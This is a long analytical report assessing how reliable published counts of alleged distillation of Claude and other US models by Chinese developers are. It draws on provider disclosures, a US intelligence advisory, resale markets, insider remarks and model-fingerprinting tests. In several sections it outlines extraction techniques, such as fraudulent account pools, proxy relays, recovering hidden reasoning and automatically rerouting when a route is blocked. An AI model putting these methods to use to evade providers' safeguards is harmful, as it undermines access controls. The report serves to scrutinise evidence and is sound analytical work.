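Totals depend heavily on how long the provider counted. In Anthropic's September figures, Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months and DeepSeek's covers two weeks. DeepSeek sent about three and a half times as many requests per day. Zhipu's total is less than a sixth of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is four-fifths as high because its total covers a shorter period.

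Alibaba is the only company with two dated counts. The June letter gives 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, an average of 0.64 million a day. The September report gives 151 million over 92 days, an average of 1.64 million a day, with a peak of nearly 3 million. The September total is about five times the June total, but the daily average is about two and a half times as high.

Rates can also mislead, because the provider chooses the period. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June and over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July. If the shorter period falls inside the longer one, the campaign averaged roughly 300,000 exchanges a day for those ten days and fewer than 60,000 a day for the other seven. The average over all 17 days was about 200,000 a day. Both the ten-day and 17-day averages are correct, but the ten-day average makes the campaign look about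 50% larger.

DeepSeek's rate is open to the same doubt. Anthropic does not explain why it reported 14 days in July. The campaign may have lasted 14 days, Anthropic may have examined only 14 days of records, or those may have been the busiest days of a longer campaign. Multiplying 864,000 by 365 would give 315 million a year, but nothing published supports assuming that DeepSeek kept up that pace.

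The February counts don't include rates. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges might cover a few weeks or most of a year. Anthropic says only that it caught the campaign in progress, before MiniMax released the model it was training.

### Customers' requests passed on to Claude

In some of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in September, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed their own customers' requests on to Claude. The clearest figure is for Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, which relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

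Anthropic supports the claim with details from the requests. One user, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The user thought they were using Kimi. An engineer building a system for a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords. Data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry came through DeepSeek. People handling such material would probably not knowingly send it to an American company, so the cases are fairly good evidence of relaying, provided Anthropic has identified the users correctly.

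Relayed exchanges are weaker evidence of distillation, because a relayed answer has an immediate commercial use in serving a customer. A company whose own model was struggling, or whose servers were full, might relay requests without intending to train on the answers. Anthropic says Moonshot "captured and saved at least a portion" of the exchanges and built a system to recover Claude's reasoning from them. That establishes a purpose for the saved exchanges but not their number, so anywhere from a small fraction to all of the 300,000 exchanges in those ten days could have become training material.

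Anthropic also doesn't divide its totals into relayed requests and others. The relaying it measured, 30,000 requests a day, would make up about 12% of Moonshot's daily average. This suggests that most of the 23 million requests weren't relayed, unless Moonshot relayed far more at other times. There is no figure for DeepSeek's relayed requests, so outsiders can't tell whether they make up a tenth of the 12.1 million or most of it.

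Xiaomi's requests came from recorded sessions with its own MiMo models. Anthropic found no sign that Xiaomi used Claude's answers to serve those customers, so the requests had little evident purpose apart from preparing training data. Xiaomi's count is the smallest in the September report, but a higher share of it may be distillation in the strict sense than in the larger counts. Anthropic also suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro to attract developers whose sessions it could reuse, because most of the traffic to Claude began just as the extended trial was ending. The timing is consistent with this, but companies commonly offer free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi may have decided to reuse the recorded sessions only afterwards.

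### Why the counts do not add up to a total

SCSP, which reproduces Anthropic's February and June counts, gives a headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges. Beside it are the figures for four companies:

28.8 million + 13 million + 3.4 million + 0.15 million = 45.35 million

The smaller total evidently comes from adding Alibaba's 28.8 million exchanges to the "over 16 million" that Anthropic gave for the other three companies together, a figure rounded down from 16.55 million. SCSP notes the mismatch and keeps both numbers. The missing 550,000 exchanges are a small share of 45 million, but they are more than three times DeepSeek's February count and more than Xiaomi's September count, so rounding a large total can leave out as many exchanges as a small campaign contains.

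When SCSP published its total in October, Anthropic had already reported 151 million exchanges for Alibaba alone. Adding the September figures to the earlier ones would give about 235 million, but that total would be wrong for several reasons.

Alibaba's two periods overlap from 1 May to 5 June, 36 of the 45 days covered by the June letter. If Alibaba's traffic was even over those 45 days, about 23 million exchanges appear in both counts. If it was uneven, the overlap could be anything up to the full 28.8 million. The September count alone is the better single figure for Alibaba, though it leaves out the last nine days of April.

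Even without the overlap, the total would combine different kinds of exchanges. Alibaba's mostly concern reasoning that it wanted to copy from Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Most of Zhipu's were used to clean material it had already distilled. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's include customer requests, an unknown share of which were saved. One training example may also take several exchanges, since a company can ask a question, make another request to recover the hidden reasoning, and then send the result back for cleaning or grading. A developer that cleaned its data carefully would therefore appear to have distilled more than one that saved every answer without cleaning it.

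Account counts are also hard to add together. SCSP cites about 49,000 fraudulent accounts across the February and June disclosures, which is the sum of Anthropic's 24,000 and 25,000. That sum is not the number of accounts active at any one time, because resellers replace banned accounts, and it may count some accounts twice, because a reseller can serve several distillers. If the network of more than 20,000 accounts that Anthropic described in February is part of the 24,000, then one reseller supplied most of the accounts in that disclosure.

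Even the two account figures for Alibaba are hard to reconcile. The June letter mentions almost 25,000 accounts, while the September report gives nearly 5,000 for the first of two main pools. A second pool of about 20,000 would explain the difference, as would a later decision by Anthropic that some of the original 25,000 belonged to someone else. Anthropic gives neither the size of the second pool nor a new total.

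### Has distillation grown?

Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek in February and 12.1 million in September, about 81 times as many. At its July rate, DeepSeek would have reached the February figure in just over four hours. Moonshot's count rose from 3.4 million to 23 million, nearly sevenfold. The September figures include no count for MiniMax, which had the largest in February.

A published count depends on more than how much a company extracted. Roughly,

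published count = relevant exchanges × share that meets the definition × share that the provider detects

where "relevant exchanges" means every use of the teacher in preparing training data. All three factors may have risen at once. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that Anthropic detected 10% of DeepSeek's traffic in the first period and 60% in the second, a sixfold increase. Suppose too that it moved from a narrow definition to one four times as broad, which is about the difference that the definition makes for Zhipu. Together these changes would multiply the count by 24. DeepSeek's actual use would then have to rise only 3.4 times to produce an 81-fold increase in the published figure.

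There is some evidence for each of the other explanations. Anthropic strengthened its distillation classifiers earlier in 2026, when it launched Fable 5. Its September account of DeepSeek includes customers whose requests DeepSeek relayed, while its February account does not. What one exchange represents may also have changed. An AI agent working on a programming task typically sends a new request after each step, so one task can produce dozens of exchanges. DeepSeek relayed requests from customers who used this kind of tool, so the count attributed to it could have risen much faster than the number of tasks.

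Even so, better detection is unlikely to explain the whole increase, although the size of any real growth is unknown. If the definitions and the lengths of the two periods were the same, Anthropic would have had to miss almost 99% of DeepSeek's traffic in February. A provider could miss that much if the company used a reseller nobody had yet connected to it, but that would be a very large failure. The growth could also be larger than the totals suggest, because the length of the February period is unstated. If the 150,000 exchanges took place over 90 days, DeepSeek's daily rate rose more than 500-fold. Lambert's guess that the February requests belonged to a small experiment is consistent with real growth, since a company that found the experiment useful would naturally expand it.

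Alibaba should be the better test because both of its counts have dates. At face value, they mean that at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after 5 June, or about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the rate in the letter. But Anthropic may have discovered more of Alibaba's May traffic after sending the letter, in which case the letter's rate was too low and the acceleration was smaller. A corrected figure for 22 April to 5 June would show whether it did, but Anthropic has not published one.

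Anthropic could separate growth from changes in counting in several ways:

- **Recount old traffic with new methods.** If the current classifiers and account links found millions of DeepSeek exchanges in the records behind the February disclosure, the company's rise would be mostly a matter of detection. This works only if Anthropic kept the records.
- **Count new traffic by the old definition.** Leaving out relayed requests and data cleaning would show how much of the rise comes from including them.
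- **Publish the share of all traffic.** Claude's total use has presumably grown as well, and a fixed share of a growing total would still produce rising counts.
- **Count tasks as well as exchanges.** An agent that sends 50 requests to fix one bug would then count once.

In October the reported figures fell after earlier rises, but Anthropic measured the fall in a different unit. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic's own summary of the announcement makes the much broader claim of a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", which can include more than extracting reasoning. Most of Zhipu's exchanges in June, for example, were outside the system that handled extracted reasoning. A defence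 that blocked all extraction of reasoning would have stopped the supply of new traces to clean, but Zhipu could still have used Claude to grade answers, write tasks and filter its other data.

Anthropic also did not publish a starting number of tokens, so readers cannot combine the fall with the September counts. Taking 90% off Alibaba's 1.64 million exchanges a day would not give a reliable figure for the current rate.

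### What the providers stand to gain

All of these figures come from companies with an interest in how people read them. Chinese developers sell, and often give away, models that compete with American ones. Johnson describes Kimi as one of several that offer good-enough performance free or at low cost. A customer who believes Kimi is partly a copy of Claude may think less of Moonshot's engineers or worry about the legal risk of using Kimi.

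The policy interest is more explicit. In its February announcement, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, which the company has long supported. It said that people wrongly treat fast Chinese progress as proof that the restrictions have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also said that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. A count of exchanges can't establish the first claim, because it doesn't measure how much the student models gained.

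Anthropic addressed its June letter to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee before a hearing on AI, according to the Reuters story in AsiaOne. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported for The Next Web that White House officials also received the accusation. In the letter, Anthropic warned that distillation would help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Three months later, it said it had observed no attempts to distil Mythos Preview. The two statements are compatible, since a company can catch up by copying weaker models, but in the letter Anthropic linked a count of ordinary Claude traffic to the model that worried Washington most. OpenAI also called for legislation and stronger export controls alongside its November figures, according to 新智元.

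Many people responded to the February disclosure by pointing to Anthropic's own conduct. In the Fortune article *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, Lichtenberg (2026) noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. He added that American AI companies defend their own data collection as fair use while demanding action against foreign companies that copy them. The complaint about inconsistency is reasonable, but it is not evidence about whether MiniMax sent 13 million requests.

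The more useful form of the criticism is that Anthropic chose which companies to name, which days to count, whether to include cleaning and relaying in the total, and when to publish. It could have made each choice to suit itself without reporting a false number. It used a broad definition for Zhipu's total and an unexplained fortnight for DeepSeek's, and different choices might have made either figure much smaller.

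Providers also have reasons to keep the numbers down. When Anthropic published its count of 151 million exchanges, it admitted that a company it bars from its service had used it on that scale for three months. Disclosure also carries some political risk, because a provider that tells Washington how easily Chinese companies get in can't be sure that the response will affect only those companies. Two days after the date of the June letter, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models over fears that Chinese military intelligence might use them, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Reuters doesn't connect the restriction to the letter.

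Defenders of the disclosures reply that only the providers have the records, so there is no other evidence to use. They can add that Anthropic named companies, dates and techniques, which makes its claims easier to contradict than a vague complaint. Just Security goes further and presents the February disclosures by three American developers as a single pattern, which overstates how well they support one another. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed the extraction attempts it saw to researchers and private companies around the world and named none of them. OpenAI's memo did accuse DeepSeek, but apparently without giving a count, so it supports Anthropic's accusation against the company but not the figure of 150,000.

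The evidence against Moonshot is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI both accuse it of extracting hidden reasoning during the summer of 2026, and they describe closely related techniques. According to Johnson, outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so the evidence for the technique does not come only from the providers. The attribution to Moonshot is less certain. OpenAI cited no technical evidence for it and declined to give CyberScoop more detail "for security reasons". OpenAI had also shared information about the incident with industry groups, so the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently.

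The published volumes still come only from the providers. An outside auditor could test them without publishing anything useful to distillers, by drawing a random sample from the 151 million exchanges and checking how many came from Alibaba and how many were attempts to obtain training data. A sample of 1,000 would be enough to estimate either share to within about three percentage points.

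## Government, market and insider evidence

US intelligence agencies can obtain evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot, such as a Chinese company's internal messages, so they could in principle confirm the providers' counts independently. The fullest government account so far is the joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Neither StepFun nor xAI's Grok appears in the providers' published counts, so the agencies evidently had some information beyond those counts.

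The agencies' figures are too vague to add much. "Millions" of exchanges could mean 2 million or 900 million, and in the same month Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The agencies give an amount only for Zhipu, "billions of tokens" of GPT-5.5 data by mid-2026. For the other five companies, they list models and skills without amounts.

### What the agencies' judgement rests on

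The advisory's most consequential claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Scale alone cannot show this, so the inference depends on how sophisticated the campaigns were. The agencies describe systems that automatically switch routes when a provider blocks one, and that check whether a provider has deliberately degraded its answers. The checks are good evidence that the companies valued the answers, since few people would build them for data they didn't mean to use. But a company can put serious engineering into a supplement too. The agencies give no breakdown of training data and no comparison with spending on the companies' own RL, even for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which they cover in the most detail.

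The agencies also assert that distillation makes development faster and cheaper, but they do not estimate how much time or money it saves. They call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. The figure is easy to misread, but DeepSeek had already stated in its V3 technical report that it covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments.

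Some details suggest that the agencies saw more than they published. The skills that DeepSeek allegedly copied include "API rule-driven tasks" and "coach/assistant capabilities", which read more like data set labels than an analyst's categories. These terms could have come from inside DeepSeek or from a provider that had sorted DeepSeek's prompts. The agencies don't explain where they got them, and may have good reasons to protect a source.

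Other details suggest that the agencies compiled their account carelessly. The list of models that Moonshot distilled includes both "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana", which are two names for the same Google model. It also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which is freely downloadable, so Moonshot could have used it without disguising its access. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code to write and refine its own software, which may break Anthropic's rules but doesn't necessarily put any of Claude's output into a training set.

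It is also unclear how independent the government's evidence is of the providers'. In a White House memorandum of 23 April (NSTM-4), quoted by Lawfare, Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, described campaigns using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Anthropic had reported about 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so Kratsios may have been repeating its figure. Axios reported that he also promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, including the tactics behind the campaigns, and agreement between the government and the companies is weaker evidence once they exchange information.

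The agencies add that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. CNAS offers some support for this, citing a House committee's finding that large transfer stations send traffic over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom. Chinese law requires carriers to cooperate with the security services, so the state could have known about the traffic, but this doesn't show that it ordered or looked at it.

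A court might test the evidence better, since it can compel both sides to hand over records. According to Caixin Global, a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance thinks American companies have preferred lobbying to suing because neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough to support a lawsuit.

### Models that came out too late

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the original V3 on 26 December 2024 and the original R1 on 20 January 2025, and most of the twelve models came out after both. But DeepSeek kept publishing new versions under the same names, so the table pairs each American model with the first version of R1 or V3 released after it.

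| Model on the agencies' list | Public release | Next version of R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original V3, 26 December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Original V3 |
| "GPT-4 Mini", probably GPT-4o mini or GPT-4.1 mini | July 2024 or April 2025 | Original V3 or R1-0528 |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| "GPT-4 Nano", probably GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
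| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | April 2025 | R1-0528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

The later versions explain how every model on the list could have helped to train a model called R1 or V3, but not how the campaign could have ended in mid-2025. Grok 4's July release could loosely count as mid-2025, and perhaps the two August releases could too, but nobody outside Anthropic and its testers could have distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the end of September. The most likely explanation is that the campaign ran until late 2025 and the agencies wrote the wrong end date, possibly because they merged reports covering different months.

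A wrong end date weakens the agencies' argument about cost, though DeepSeek may still have distilled these models. The $5.6 million figure comes from the report on the original V3. At most three of the twelve models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) existed when DeepSeek trained the original V3, so distilled data from the other nine cannot be a hidden cost of training it.

Similar gaps appear elsewhere in the advisory. The agencies date Moonshot's campaign from "at least mid-2025" and say that GPT-4o data went into Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025. Either the collection began some months earlier, which "at least" allows, or the data went into a later version of K2. The agencies also say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve M2, but M2 came out in October 2025, three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. The claim could refer to the updated M2 released in December.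 StepFun's list fits its period without any such assumption.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, is harder to settle. Six days after the release, Kratsios accused the company of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation, using it on Anthropic's Fable, and acquiring restricted Nvidia chips, as Quartz (2026) reported. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that Moonshot had "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model".

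In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, published in August, between those two accusations, Lambert instead judged that, given the timeline, Fable 5 "likely had no impact as a distillation teacher" for K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. He thought it could help future models.

Moonshot would have had little time to train K3 on Fable 5's answers. On 24 June, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that new export controls had led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for everyone about two weeks before. Fable was therefore available before roughly 10 June, at least five weeks before K3's release, and then unavailable for part of those five weeks. Lambert explains that an initial round of SFT on a teacher's answers only begins a long process, in which the developer then generates and filters more data and trains the model with extensive RL. A company could fit one more round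 of fine-tuning into a few weeks, but answers collected in June could hardly have shaped the early stages of a model released in mid-July.

The agencies describe what Moonshot extracted and what it wanted the data for, while Lambert writes about the effect on the finished model, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Moonshot could have collected a lot of Fable's output for K3, then either found that most of it arrived too late or saved it for an update. Lambert relied on public dates and has not seen Moonshot's training records. The agencies may have seen something closer to those records but have published none of it. The public evidence makes it plausible that Moonshot extracted data from Fable but unlikely that Fable contributed much to K3 as first released.

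Anthropic's own reports don't resolve the matter. In its September report, Anthropic says that Zhipu's employees switched from Fable to two models they judged less protected. That suggests Fable was a difficult target, though Moonshot may have had more success. Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges for Moonshot runs to the end of July, so some of them may have come too late for K3. The traffic OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July certainly came too late.

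### The resale market

Transfer stations advertise openly, so outsiders can study them without a provider's help. Researchers at CNAS used Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, to look for two programs that transfer stations commonly run. They found disproportionately many installations in Hong Kong and Singapore compared with similar software, but did not publish the number. Qian (2026) noticed in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April. Both observations point to Singapore as a probable entry point for Chinese traffic, but neither shows what the traffic is for. A Shodan scan can detect that a program is running but can't measure how many requests pass through it. Some installations may belong to ordinary firms that share one account among their staff.

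CNAS also looked at the Chinese shopping sites Xianyu and Taobao, where the top reseller of Claude access had completed more than 50,000 transactions. This shows real demand but not the volume of use, because a transaction could be a few yuan of credit or a month's heavy use. The shop would have sold 5 million exchanges at 100 per sale, or 150 million at 3,000 per sale. The higher figure is about as many as Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

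Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, has described this market in the most detail. Separate businesses supply the accounts, run the relays and sell to the public, and few operators control the whole chain. The customers include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that use Claude for internal work. Many are attracted by prices that can be as low as a tenth of Anthropic's. Qian criticises Anthropic and the White House for describing proxies as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for distillation, when the laboratories are using a market that mostly serves other people.

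For that reason, the size of the market is at best a loose upper bound on the distillation that passes through it. Even complete sales records would mostly cover people who wanted help with their code. CNAS reports that one large transfer station, CloseAI, claims Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as clients. This is weak evidence of distillation, because the claim comes from CloseAI's own marketing and engineers at all three companies have everyday uses for Claude.

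Sales can also overstate how much Claude output buyers received, because some proxy operators substitute a cheaper model and customers can't easily tell which model answered. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxies by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany. Access sold as "Gemini-2.5" scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for Google's official service. A distiller that bought from such a proxy could train on the answers of a weak model, possibly a Chinese one. The quality checks that the intelligence agencies describe would help catch both these substitutions and answers that a provider had degraded on purpose.

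The size of the public resale market is not a firm upper limit on distillation either, because companies also use cloud services or, as MiniMax allegedly did, set up their own proxy. Transfer stations can also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Records of coding sessions are especially valuable because they contain real problems and answers that the user accepted. Several Chinese developers have claimed that cheap access merely attracts customers and that operators make their real profit from the logs.

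Qian writes that it "remains unverified" whether operators systematically collect and sell logs, and to whom, although she found data sets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear origin on the public site Hugging Face. Four months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors. If that is true, there is at least one large buyer. Qian drew on informal conversations, public discussions and desk research, which are good sources for prices and how the trade works but cannot establish its volume.

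### Engineers, academics and published papers

People who have worked in Chinese AI could reveal what providers cannot see, such as how much distilled text a company kept. The published statements reveal much less. CNAS relies on two people for its view that Chinese developers consider distillation essential. One is Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who wrote that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". He was writing about the American companies' alliance against distillation, so CNAS is probably right that he meant distillation. But he was urging companies to change, and CNAS does not report that he has worked for any of them.

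The other is Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer. CNAS says only that he "appeared" to confirm that distillation is widespread when interviewed for Into Asia's podcast episode *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Zhang spent about a year in Seed, ByteDance's main AI department, working on mathematical proofs that a computer can check. When the interviewer asked whether other Chinese companies also chased benchmark scores, he replied that he had little first-hand experience of them and was going by what friends had told him. ByteDance isn't one of the six companies the agencies accuse, so he is poorly placed to confirm those accusations.

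Zhang's account is better evidence of the motive for distillation. He recalled that leaders at Seed cared mainly about the benchmarks they were responsible for, and that an engineer whose model fell short could expect a worse evaluation. Distillation would be tempting there because it can raise a score quickly. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to have seen the same temptation. He told an internal meeting that AI development needs patience "rather than using others' output to achieve short-term leaderboard rankings", according to company sources whose account appeared in English in The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation*.

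TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026) reports that Zhang also accepted that the team might temporarily fall behind its rivals. He apparently believes that distillation gives a real but short-lived advantage, and he would know more about this than most outsiders. But the account came from unnamed employees through the state-backed outlet The Paper, within weeks of American sanctions threats, when ByteDance had good reason to want it known. TechNode also notes that the remarks did not amount to a company-wide ban on all distillation.

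CNAS also suggests that Chinese developers may depend on distillation because China has only a small industry selling expert-written training data and RL tasks. American developers buy these from specialist firms such as Scale AI and Mechanize. But Chinese developers could produce the material in-house, so the industry's size is weak evidence of how they get it.

*Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), a review for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, covers dozens of Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026. In one paper, researchers at Xidian University and a police counterterrorism laboratory generated eight answers to each question with OpenAI's InstructGPT and corrected the weaker ones by hand before training on them. In another, a military unit distilled GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarise computer code almost as well.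 The researchers published this work under their own names, which makes it stronger evidence than an anonymous remark.

Cheung's military examples, though, come from universities, army units and state-owned institutes, not from the product teams at Alibaba or Moonshot, and the work is on the scale of an academic experiment. Cheung estimates that publication takes one to two years, so the papers describe experiments on older models, from 2023 and 2024, and he reasonably treats them as a lower bound. He doesn't explain how he chose the papers or how many distillation papers he set aside as harmless. A search for troubling examples will find some in any country's large research literature, and without a total nobody can tell how typical they are.

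Several of Cheung's references also need checking. He describes a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as an attempt to hide distillation attacks from detection. The reference leads to a paper on a different problem, backdoors in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model and one of them secretly tampers with it. Three more references, on hidden commands in images, watermark removal and a classifier distilled from Claude, don't match the papers described in the text. Judging by the titles, these three are just in the wrong order, so the papers may well contain what Cheung describes.

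The summary at the top of Cheung's article calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese models, but the conclusion calls its role "not decisive". The papers he describes can't settle which is right, because none of them measures how much distillation from an American model contributed to a leading Chinese one.

### Replies from China

When American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3 in July, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a translation from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both statements can be true if Chinese companies distil only their own and each other's models, but they can also be read as a denial and an excuse.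 Beijing also accused American companies of distillation and threatened countermeasures, according to DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026).

In April, the Foreign Ministry called the White House's claims "groundless". Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted that reply in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the state-run Global Times in June after Anthropic accused Alibaba. Their main source was Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also named three months later. Tian attributed the accusation to American anxiety about losing "technological hegemony" and said Chinese companies had advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. He did not discuss the 25,000 accounts or the requests that Anthropic said came from them. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment by publication.

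A longer reply, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), repeats Anthropic's February count of 16 million exchanges without disputing it. It argues that the criticism is unfair, because American universities trained well-known models such as Alpaca and Vicuna on the output of GPT models and few people called that theft. It also argues that distillation is less important than critics suggest, because frontier models now depend heavily on RL and efficient design, and a company can't acquire DeepSeek's more efficient architecture by copying another model's answers. This is a fair objection to the claim that Chinese models are mere copies, but it doesn't settle how much of their training data came from American models, and the provider counts are evidence about that.

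Fudan's example of an American company doing the same thing is weaker, because it wasn't distillation and required no false accounts. The software company Cursor built its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had published for others to use. Cursor acknowledged this only after developers found Kimi's name in the system's responses.

The Fudan article also comes close to a concession when it predicts that American measures against distillation could suddenly raise costs in the late stages of training and leave a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data. If so, someone must now be getting a useful amount of that data from American models. The legal scholar Han Shuo of Xiangtan University goes further in a paper that Cheung reviewed. Han considers the American companies' bans on distillation practically unenforceable and proposes that Beijing let Chinese developers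 distil foreign models for a set fee, whether or not the owners agree. Neither author speaks for an accused company, but both assume that Chinese developers want to use these models as teachers.

The ministries deny that the distillation happened, while the commentators mostly argue that it doesn't matter or isn't wrong. Neither Tian nor the Fudan article offers another explanation for the false accounts or for the requests that Anthropic and OpenAI traced to particular companies. An accused company could answer much more specifically. Moonshot, for instance, could do much to settle the argument over Fable by publishing the date it finalised K3's training data and a list of that data's sources.

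## Testing a finished model for signs of its teacher

Outsiders can examine the models a company releases, though they cannot see its training records. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run one and read the probability it gives to each token. If training on Claude's answers leaves a lasting mark, a researcher could find it without help from Anthropic or the model's developer, and others could repeat the test.

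### Names and writing style

The best-known sign is a model that gives the wrong name. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 called themselves Claude in some conversations, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Секретный промпт превращает китайский ИИ в честного американского диссидента*. Telling the models that they were Claude also removed much of their political censorship. *Kimi ya no se presenta como Claude* (RedUSERS, 2026) reports that there were enough similar accounts about Kimi for two researchers to investigate them, and that Kimi had stopped introducing itself as Claude by 28 July, twelve days after K3 came out.

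A chatbot learns its name from text, so if another developer's model calls itself Claude, this suggests that text containing "I am Claude" somehow got into its training data. A correct name is hardly evidence of anything, because a developer can fix the name with a little fine-tuning or a hidden line of instructions.

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, tried to use such slips to measure distillation. The team, mostly from Chinese universities and research institutes, asked eight models questions such as which company had developed them. An automated tool repeatedly rewrote the prompts to provoke slips, and another model judged the replies. The strict score counts only replies that claim another known identity. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max both scored about 25%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao hardly ever slipped.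 Of Qwen-Max's slips, 32% involved Claude, and some were worded much like Claude's own replies.

These rates come from deliberate attempts to trip the models up. When the team left out prompts containing identity keywords, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 7%. The rate also fell after instruction training. The largest Qwen 2.5 model slipped in 21% of attempts before this training and in none afterwards, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in the comparison went from 29% to 8%. Lee and colleagues conclude that base models show more distillation, but instruction training can't undo earlier distillation, and developers often use a teacher's answers at that stage. More likely, the base models picked up chatbots' descriptions of themselves from the web, and instruction training then taught them their own names.

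Microsoft's Phi-4 is a useful check because its developers relied heavily on GPT output, yet it did not score highest. Its answers mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft and OpenAI together, as its maker, which suggests that its developers had curated the text about its identity.

The same team had a model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely other models' answers resembled those of GPT-4o. Phi-4 scored 4.05, the same as Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus and slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 scored 4.68 for resemblance to OpenAI's o1-preview, while OpenAI's later o1 scored 4.50. Yet the models that DeepSeek openly distilled from R1 scored between 3.2 and 3.8 for resemblance to R1. If the ratings measured distillation, these models should have scored near the top. The ratings probably depend a good deal on whether both models write clear and correct solutions.

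Particular habits of style are more distinctive. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports numbered "Step" headings in all 200 of the Llama 3.3 answers checked, and "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. But a customised prompt can keep such habits out of the teacher's answers, in which case the student won't learn them.

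### Other ways to acquire a resemblance

A student model can pick up Claude's habits without the student's developer sending Claude a request. People post chatbot conversations online, and any developer that collects text from the web will pick some up. This could easily explain why a model gives the wrong name for itself. It is a less plausible explanation for detailed imitation of reasoning that providers hide, although Qian found data sets of Claude's reasoning on a public site.

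Two models could also resemble each other because their developers bought data from the same supplier. A firm that sells expert-written answers may supply several developers, and its writers may use a chatbot to produce the answers. In SenseTime's case, the vendors allegedly sold real Claude transcripts, and a test on the finished model could not distinguish these from answers that SenseTime had collected itself. Even if a test proved that a model was trained on Claude's text, it would not show who obtained the text or how, and the accusation of adversarial distillation depends on both.

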